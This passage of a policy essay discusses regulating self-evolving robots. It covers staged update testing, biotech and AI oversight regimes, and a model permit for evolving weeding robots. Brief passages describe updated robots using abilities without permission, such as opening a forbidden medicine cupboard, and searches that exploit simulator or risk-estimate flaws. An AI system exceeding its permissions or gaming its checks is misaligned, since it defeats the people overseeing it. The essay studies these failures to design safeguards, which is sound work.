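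Only a release could show what a population of self-reproducing machines would do to a river valley over thirty years, and the release could not be undone if the results were bad. Researchers can learn part of this from separate experiments, such as one with robots that work in the valley but cannot reproduce and another with robots that reproduce indoors. Giving up the rest seems reasonable, at least until somebody identifies a benefit that depends on machines reproducing outdoors without help.

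### What delay costs

Growers' more pressing complaint is that testing delays machines that could prevent harm. A driverless tractor can prevent rollovers, and a weeding robot can replace herbicide, so every season of testing has victims too. These victims are as real as those of a robot accident, though harder to identify.

In several cases, the benefit does not depend on the risky feature. A farmer can already run a driverless tractor in an empty field. A weeding robot can replace herbicide while running on a controller that engineers evolved in simulation and then froze. Confining the evolution delays improvements to the robot but need not delay its first use.

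Delay is harder to justify for machines that must work near people. Suppose 1,000 tractors would prevent five injuries a year if they were sound, but there is a 10% chance that they have a hidden fault that would cause 100 injuries a year. Holding them back for a two-year trial that reliably found the fault would lead to 0.9 × 10, or nine expected injuries, because sound tractors would have prevented ten in that time. Releasing them at once would lead to 0.1 × 50, or five expected injuries, if the manufacturer discovered the fault after six months and recalled every machine. If discovery took two years, the figure would be 0.1 × 200, or 20.

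So a long trial is not always the safer choice when a maker can recall its machine. Quick accident reporting can save more people than another year of testing, and a regulator that improves reporting can shorten its trials. But the calculation adds together risks to different people. The tractor protects drivers but might run over pickers, so a lower total does not settle whether the pickers should bear that risk without agreeing to it.

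The argument for early release fails for self-copying systems, because by the time the danger is clear, they may have formed a population that nobody can remove. Müller and colleagues want regulators to act before the risk is clearly imminent.

### When an update changes the category

A home robot might change considerably within a few months of a regulator approving it. It may behave differently or have a new gripper or a new model, and the approval would then no longer describe it accurately.

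Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, distinguish adaptive robots, which adjust their behaviour within a given system, from self-evolving ones, which change the system that produces the behaviour, such as their goals, model structure or body. Asked to make tea, their hypothetical home robot looks up the user's preferences and its own past failures, breaks the job into steps and predicts which cupboard holds the cup. It later refines its model from what went wrong, and may replace its gripper if better software is not enough. Feng and colleagues state that no existing system combines all these changes in one loop.

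Their framework selects the update with the best predicted performance, subject to a limit on estimated risk, so better performance cannot justify exceeding that limit. But a search through many possible updates will tend to find ones whose risk is underestimated, just as evolution finds the flaws in a simulator. The risk estimate therefore needs a check that the robot did not use to choose the update.

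Feng and colleagues propose testing changes to a robot first in simulation and then with real components connected to a simulated environment (hardware in the loop). The robot would log changes to its software and hardware, and could return to an earlier safe configuration. In safety-critical uses, a person would have to authorise changes to its goals, model structure or body.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) turns a similar idea into a seven-stage procedure. Each new version is only a candidate for deployment until it passes a series of tests. The first tests check that it is compatible with the rest of the robot, and a sandbox test follows. The candidate then does a shadow run, working alongside the current version without controlling the robot. If it passes, it takes over under monitoring. The operator can restore the old version at any stage.

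A shadow run is a useful step between simulation and real use, because the candidate receives real camera images while its mistakes break nothing. But when the candidate would have acted differently from the old version, nobody learns what would have happened. For example, the candidate might have turned left into the hall when the old version turned right.

In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary tests can miss an update that improves a robot's success rate but also makes it break the rules about what it may do. For example, a home robot that has become better at opening doors might open a medicine cupboard that is off limits. Their proposed benchmark measures, among other things, how often a robot uses an ability without permission, whether its restrictions still apply after an upgrade, how quickly a person can override it and whether its records are complete.

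These proposals answer the objection fairly well for updates that arrive in batches. Permission can apply to one version, including its memory and settings, so a new version starts again in simulation while the old one stays in use. Small changes can pass quickly if the maker specified them and their tests in advance.

However, it would be safer to sort updates by what they can affect than to use the distinction between adaptive and self-evolving robots to decide which changes count as small. Feng and colleagues treat a change to a model's parameters as adaptive, yet changing only the parameters of a person detector could stop it from recognising a child. A robot needs little supervision when it learns where the cups are, but any change to how it detects people or limits its force should go through every stage.

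Staged testing works less well for a robot that changes continuously, because there may be no time to test each version. Its maker could freeze the detector and the force limits while letting the robot learn routes and preferences freely. If the maker cannot separate these parts, the robot belongs in a confined trial, however well its first version performed.

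## Who would decide, and what would a permit require?

Somebody must have the power to keep an evolving system in a confined trial. A government could divide that power among its existing agencies, leave most decisions to local committees that follow national guidelines, or create one specialised authority. The United States has long used both existing agencies and local committees for engineered organisms, so there is some evidence of how those two approaches perform, while a single licensing authority for AI is still a proposal.

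### Existing agencies sharing the work

The US Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology dates from 1986 and relies on older laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the Department of Agriculture (USDA) looks for risks to plant health, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food and animal feed. A company whose maize makes its own insecticide may have to deal with all three agencies.

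This arrangement let work start without a new law, under officials who already understood crops, pesticides and food. The agencies have also learned from mistakes. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, describes six known unauthorised releases that reached food, animal feed or crops meant for either, with no evidence of harm to health. Among other changes, the EPA stopped approving insecticidal crops for animal feed alone. In 2011 the three agencies agreed, as the auditors had recommended, to share confidential information, including trade secrets.

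The auditors also recommended a joint strategy for monitoring engineered crops after they went on sale, but the agencies never developed one. Nobody knew the total number of unauthorised releases, and the companies had detected most violations.

Supervision within one agency could be weak too. In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General found that the department's plant health service, APHIS, had no adequate way to monitor where field trials were taking place and did not consider applicants' past violations. Without that record, an agency cannot tell careless companies from unlucky ones. Genetic Literacy Project's *Audit* (2015) reports that eight developers could keep running trials despite 260 incidents of non-compliance in two years. Some such incidents are only paperwork errors, such as the wrong location on a permit, so the figure is not a count of escapes.

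Relying on old laws also leaves gaps. USDA's rules cover an engineered plant if it contains genetic material from a plant pest or if the agency considers it likely to pose a plant pest risk. The National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, an advocacy group, complained that over thirty crop varieties with silenced genes had gone unregulated as a result.

USDA tried to modernise these rules in 2020. It exempted some plants that breeders could have produced conventionally, and reviews under the new process took about 41 days on average. In December 2024 a federal court struck the rule down, partly because the agency had not analysed conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. The court let the exemptions of at least 99 plants stand. The permit process restarted in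 January 2025 and the process for releasing a crop from regulation restarted in March, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that the agency sent another rule to the White House for review in June 2026. A company that began developing a crop in 2019 has seen the rules change twice and is waiting for a third change.

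A worker safety agency might examine an evolving weeding robot's moving arm, and a communications agency might examine its radio. Neither would necessarily check whether the robot can reproduce, because laws about machinery and radios do not address reproduction.

Agencies may also make conflicting demands. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* (Thizy, Coche and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers working on modified mosquitoes have to reconcile such demands themselves. Guidance under the biodiversity convention favours small, confined trials, whereas the World Health Organization eventually needs trials large enough to show an effect on disease.

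### Local committees under national guidelines

A US university that engineers microbes normally has an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments and their containment. It has at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection with the university. The committee follows guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research.

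The main advantage is that committee members are close to the work. They can visit the laboratory and talk to its staff, and they may see the same team's work many times. National officials still learn of failures, because NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to report significant problems within 30 days. In laboratories with the two highest levels of containment, staff must immediately report any spill that may have exposed someone. Institutions must also publish the minutes of committee meetings held since June 2025.

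The guidelines apply mainly to institutions that receive NIH money for such research, so a privately funded company can often ignore them. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, asked for one system of risk assessment regardless of who funds the research. It also said reporting minimal-risk exposures to NIH was burdensome and might add little. Participants in discussions summarised by NIH (2026) wanted a clear threshold for reportable incidents and a way to report them anonymously.

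These complaints show what biosafety staff find difficult, but not how many accidents the committees prevent. In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. According to the CITI Program, which trains research staff, the draft proposes a centre to analyse incident data. The centre could help identify committees that are too lenient, which is a danger when most members work for the institution they supervise.

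Under one option that NIH (2026) considered, NIH would approve the first request to lower containment for work with dangerous microbes, and local committees could then approve later requests. This division would suit evolving robots quite well. A national authority could examine the first designs and the test methods, and a local committee could check later designs.

### One licensing authority for AI

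Several American bills would give the federal government power over the release of AI models. A 2025 bill would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Senate negotiators later drafted a provision that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

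The Sanders bill on superintelligence, which Representative Greg Casar co-sponsors, would create the most complete permit system. Developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Sanders and Casar also want the department to monitor the most capable systems at every stage, including the period before release, which European law largely exempts (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

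A single authority could build expertise, and applicants would know whom to ask. After an accident, it could not claim that another agency was responsible. A rival draft in the House of Representatives avoids licensing. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the draft relies on private audits after training and gives no federal agency a veto.

No such department exists yet, so there is no performance to assess. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the closest American example, which took place in 2026 without a licensing law. An executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model at the government's request and, according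 to press reports, received approval for a wider release 12 days later.

A central authority can act quickly, but the government did not publish its framework for these decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treats companies equally. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group and strong critic of the administration, objects to the secret criteria, and its objection would apply to any government. The group accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

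The best way to regulate evolving robots is probably to combine a lead authority with a local committee. The lead authority would consult other agencies by a fixed deadline, then issue the permit and be responsible for all of it. The committee would approve individual designs within the permit's limits. The lead authority could be an existing machinery safety agency with a specialist unit, which would be cheaper than a new department and would know more about farms. Self-copying software has a stronger case for a central authority, because a committee at one company can do little once copies reach another country.

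### A model permit for evolving weeding robots

Suppose a company wants to evolve weeding robots for lettuce farms. Its workshop builds each robot, and the robots work on a fenced two-hectare plot. People choose parents from the robots that weed best, and the workshop mixes and mutates their designs to make new robots. No robot can build or reprogram another. In the first stage, nobody works on the plot while the robots are moving.

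The permit below is an illustration. Its numbers are proposals, and the last column gives the regime or published proposal behind each clause.

| Clause | What the permit requires | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | One workshop, one named plot and one season. The permit lapses unless the authority renews it, and silence is not approval. | US field-trial permits; Cartagena Protocol |
| 2. Physical limits | No robot weighs over 15 kg or moves faster than 0.5 metres per second. Robots pull weeds with a gripper and carry no blades. | California's tractor variance; European drone rules |
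| 3. Simulation | Each design completes 3,000 varied runs without leaving the plot or touching a simulated person. The company states what the simulator omits and compares its predictions with real runs. | UN rules for driverless vehicles |
| 4. Workshop test | Each design stops for a dummy in 300 out of 300 trials, including dummies that lie down or wear no reflective vest. | FDA plans for changes to medical devices |
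| 5. Barriers | A fence, and a separate circuit that cuts the motors at the boundary. No radio links between robots, and no stock of parts on the plot. Each robot needs a digital key from the workshop every 24 hours. | EU containment rules for engineered microbes; the scarce ingredient proposed by Eiben and colleagues |
| 6. Numbers | At most 20 working robots, and at most ten new designs a month. | The central facility proposed by Eiben and colleagues |
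| 7. Ancestry | A record of each design's parents, mutations, software, test results and days on the plot. | EU traceability rules; lineage records proposed by Rana and Singh |
| 8. Halting | All robots stop if one crosses the boundary, touches a person or ignores a stop command, or if staff find an unregistered design. Only the authority can allow a restart. | California's tractor variance; EU AI Act |
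| 9. Reports | Escapes and injuries the same day, near misses within seven days, a list of designs every month, and a final report within 60 days. | NIH guidelines; US field-trial permits; a US bill on AI incidents |
| 10. Liability | The company pays for damage without anyone having to prove fault, and carries $1 million of insurance. | California's insurance rule for driverless cars, with no-fault payment added |
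| 11. Those exposed | Farmhands may refuse without losing pay, and their representative can stop the trial. Two local residents sit on the committee, which publishes its minutes. | EU AI Act; biosafety committees |
| 12. Access | Inspectors can visit without warning, interview workers privately, read the logs and borrow any robot for testing. | California's tractor variance |
| 13. Next stage | One fixed design completes 3,000 robot-hours on the plot without hitting a dummy. The company submits every result, good or bad, including measurements of soil and wildlife. | The EU's step-by-step principle; California's staged trial |

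A robot at the maximum weight and speed has ½ × 15 × 0.5², or about 1.9 joules, of kinetic energy, about the same as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen 19 centimetres. It could bruise an ankle, and its gripper could hurt a child lying in the lettuce bed, so the test with a dummy is still necessary.

The dummy test would let some poor designs through. If the workshop tested 60 designs in a six-month season and each missed 1% of people, about three would pass. This is one reason to keep people off the plot in the first stage. The simulated runs come earlier and mainly save time by eliminating bad designs before anyone builds them.

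The cap on new designs depends on how fast staff can test them. If a dummy trial takes three minutes, 300 trials of one design take 15 hours, and ten designs take 150, or roughly a month's work for one person. The cap of 20 robots assumes that two people working together can collect one every three minutes and clear the plot in an hour. A company that wanted higher caps would have to show that it could test and collect more robots.

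If the arm of design 17 trapped an engineer's finger, the workshop could use the ancestry record to find and withdraw every later design that inherited that arm. Without the record, it would have to guess which designs to withdraw or stop the whole population. If the workshop revoked a design's key, even a robot that had lost contact would stop within 24 hours. The logs should also cover what Qin and colleagues call audit completeness, which includes who requested an action, who carried it out and what check applied. They also propose measuring how quickly a person can intervene. The permit could require every robot to stop within a second of a command, in which time it would move at most half a metre.

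A near miss would not automatically halt the trial, so the company would have less reason to overlook one than Monarch had, and it would lose its permit if it hid one. Workers could also report anonymously to the authority. The seven-day deadline matches one in a bill for AI companies that PYMNTS describes. US field-trial permits allow six months for a final report, but the report on a trial that ends in October might not arrive until after the next season had begun.

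California requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. A smaller sum seems reasonable for 15-kilogram robots. Payment without proof of fault is important because a seasonal worker could hardly prove which mutation caused an injury. Insurers have no claims history for evolved robots, so they might charge a great deal or refuse coverage. The company could then deposit the money with the authority.

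The company can ask each farmhand for consent, but it cannot ask everyone who might use a nearby footpath. Thizy and colleagues explain that mosquito researchers need a decision from the whole community because residents cannot opt out individually. They found no clear official guidance on how a community should decide, and warn that guidance written by researchers may be biased. The authority should therefore run the local consultation itself. It should also ask what residents would gain, since they may live beside trials for years before any product helps them.

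The last clause encourages the company to settle on one design. By the 3/n rule, a design that runs for 500 hours without hitting a dummy could still collide as often as once every 167 hours. After 3,000 hours, that limit falls to once every 1,000 hours. Twenty copies of one design, each working eight hours a day, would reach 3,000 robot-hours in 19 days. Twenty different designs would have only about 150 hours each in that time. Staff would have to move the dummies daily and spread the test days over wet and dry weather. In the next stage, the company's engineers would walk beside the chosen robots, and then farmhands who had agreed to take part would do the same. Evolution would continue only on the fenced plot without people.

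### How the scheme could fail

A company might avoid the permit by calling its trial research, or by describing the evolving population as a product line with many models. The history of engineered crops shows why the definition that triggers regulation matters. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* notes that the current American rules depend largely on whether a developer used a plant pest, from which regulators can learn little about the finished plant. A permit for robots should instead depend on whether the system passes the evolvability test and what it can reach, whatever the company calls it.

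That remedy would also cover university experiments that endanger nobody. A short notification could replace the permit for a walled arena with no outside connections. American crop rules already distinguish between the two. PolicyRisk's *Court Ruling Sends Gene-Engineered Organism Rules Back in Time* gives the deadlines as 30 days before release for a notification and 120 days for a permit application. But applicants certify their own eligibility for a notification, so inspectors would have to check some of them.

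The company might instead move the trial to a country with weaker rules. Thizy and colleagues report fears that foreign researchers would use African countries to test unproven technology. Regulators could refuse to accept a trial's results for a later stage unless it met equivalent standards and the host country's own authority had approved it. Funders can add conditions too. In July 2026 the White House restricted a category of biological work it calls "international research of concern" (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

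Such conditions could let rich countries dictate what poorer ones may develop. The African Union has made gene drives for malaria control a research priority and wants African scientists to help lead the work. Joint reviews by neighbouring countries would fit that aim better than a foreign veto, but they take time and money to organise. Neither remedy would stop a company that never intended to sell in a stricter country.

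New designs could also arrive faster than they can be approved. At ten designs a month, the workshop would produce 40 during a 120-day application period. Crop regulators face a similar problem at a slower pace. APHIS told developers in 2026 that they still had to petition for every new "transformation event" (each separate insertion of a gene), even for the same product. It plans to let one decision cover later insertions. Under the model permit, the local committee can approve any design that stays within the limits and passes the tests.

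The limits have to be absolute, because if each design could be 5% heavier than its parent, ten generations could make the robots 63% heavier without breaking the rule. However, an absolute limit excludes designs that might be both heavier and better. The committee might also become too friendly with the workshop, so the authority should retest a random sample of approved designs. It would need staff and a test track for that.

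Regulators may be unable to see what they are supposed to supervise. American crop inspectors had the power to enter fields but left companies to find most violations. In AI, a coalition argues in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, and calls for mandatory independent audits. The Sanders bill would give the government complete access to developers' physical and digital infrastructure, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

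The model permit requires less, because 20 robots on one plot do not justify access to everything a company owns. Someone still has to read the logs. An agency that collects designs from every company would also attract thieves. It could leave most files with the companies and keep only digital fingerprints of them, which would reveal later alterations. The agency would then depend on the companies to preserve the originals, so the permit should treat a missing file as a violation.

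Small companies may be unable to afford any of this. One full-time tester is a minor expense for a tractor manufacturer but a fifth of a five-person start-up's staff. Faster decisions would help, and small and medium-sized firms made up a substantial share of applicants under USDA's quicker process. A government could also provide a public test field, standard dummies and a shared simulator, and base its fees on company size.

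Taxpayers would bear part of that cost. The shared simulator would also create a safety risk, because every company's robots could evolve to exploit the same flaw in it. The public test field should therefore include conditions that the simulator does not model, and its managers should change them without warning the companies.
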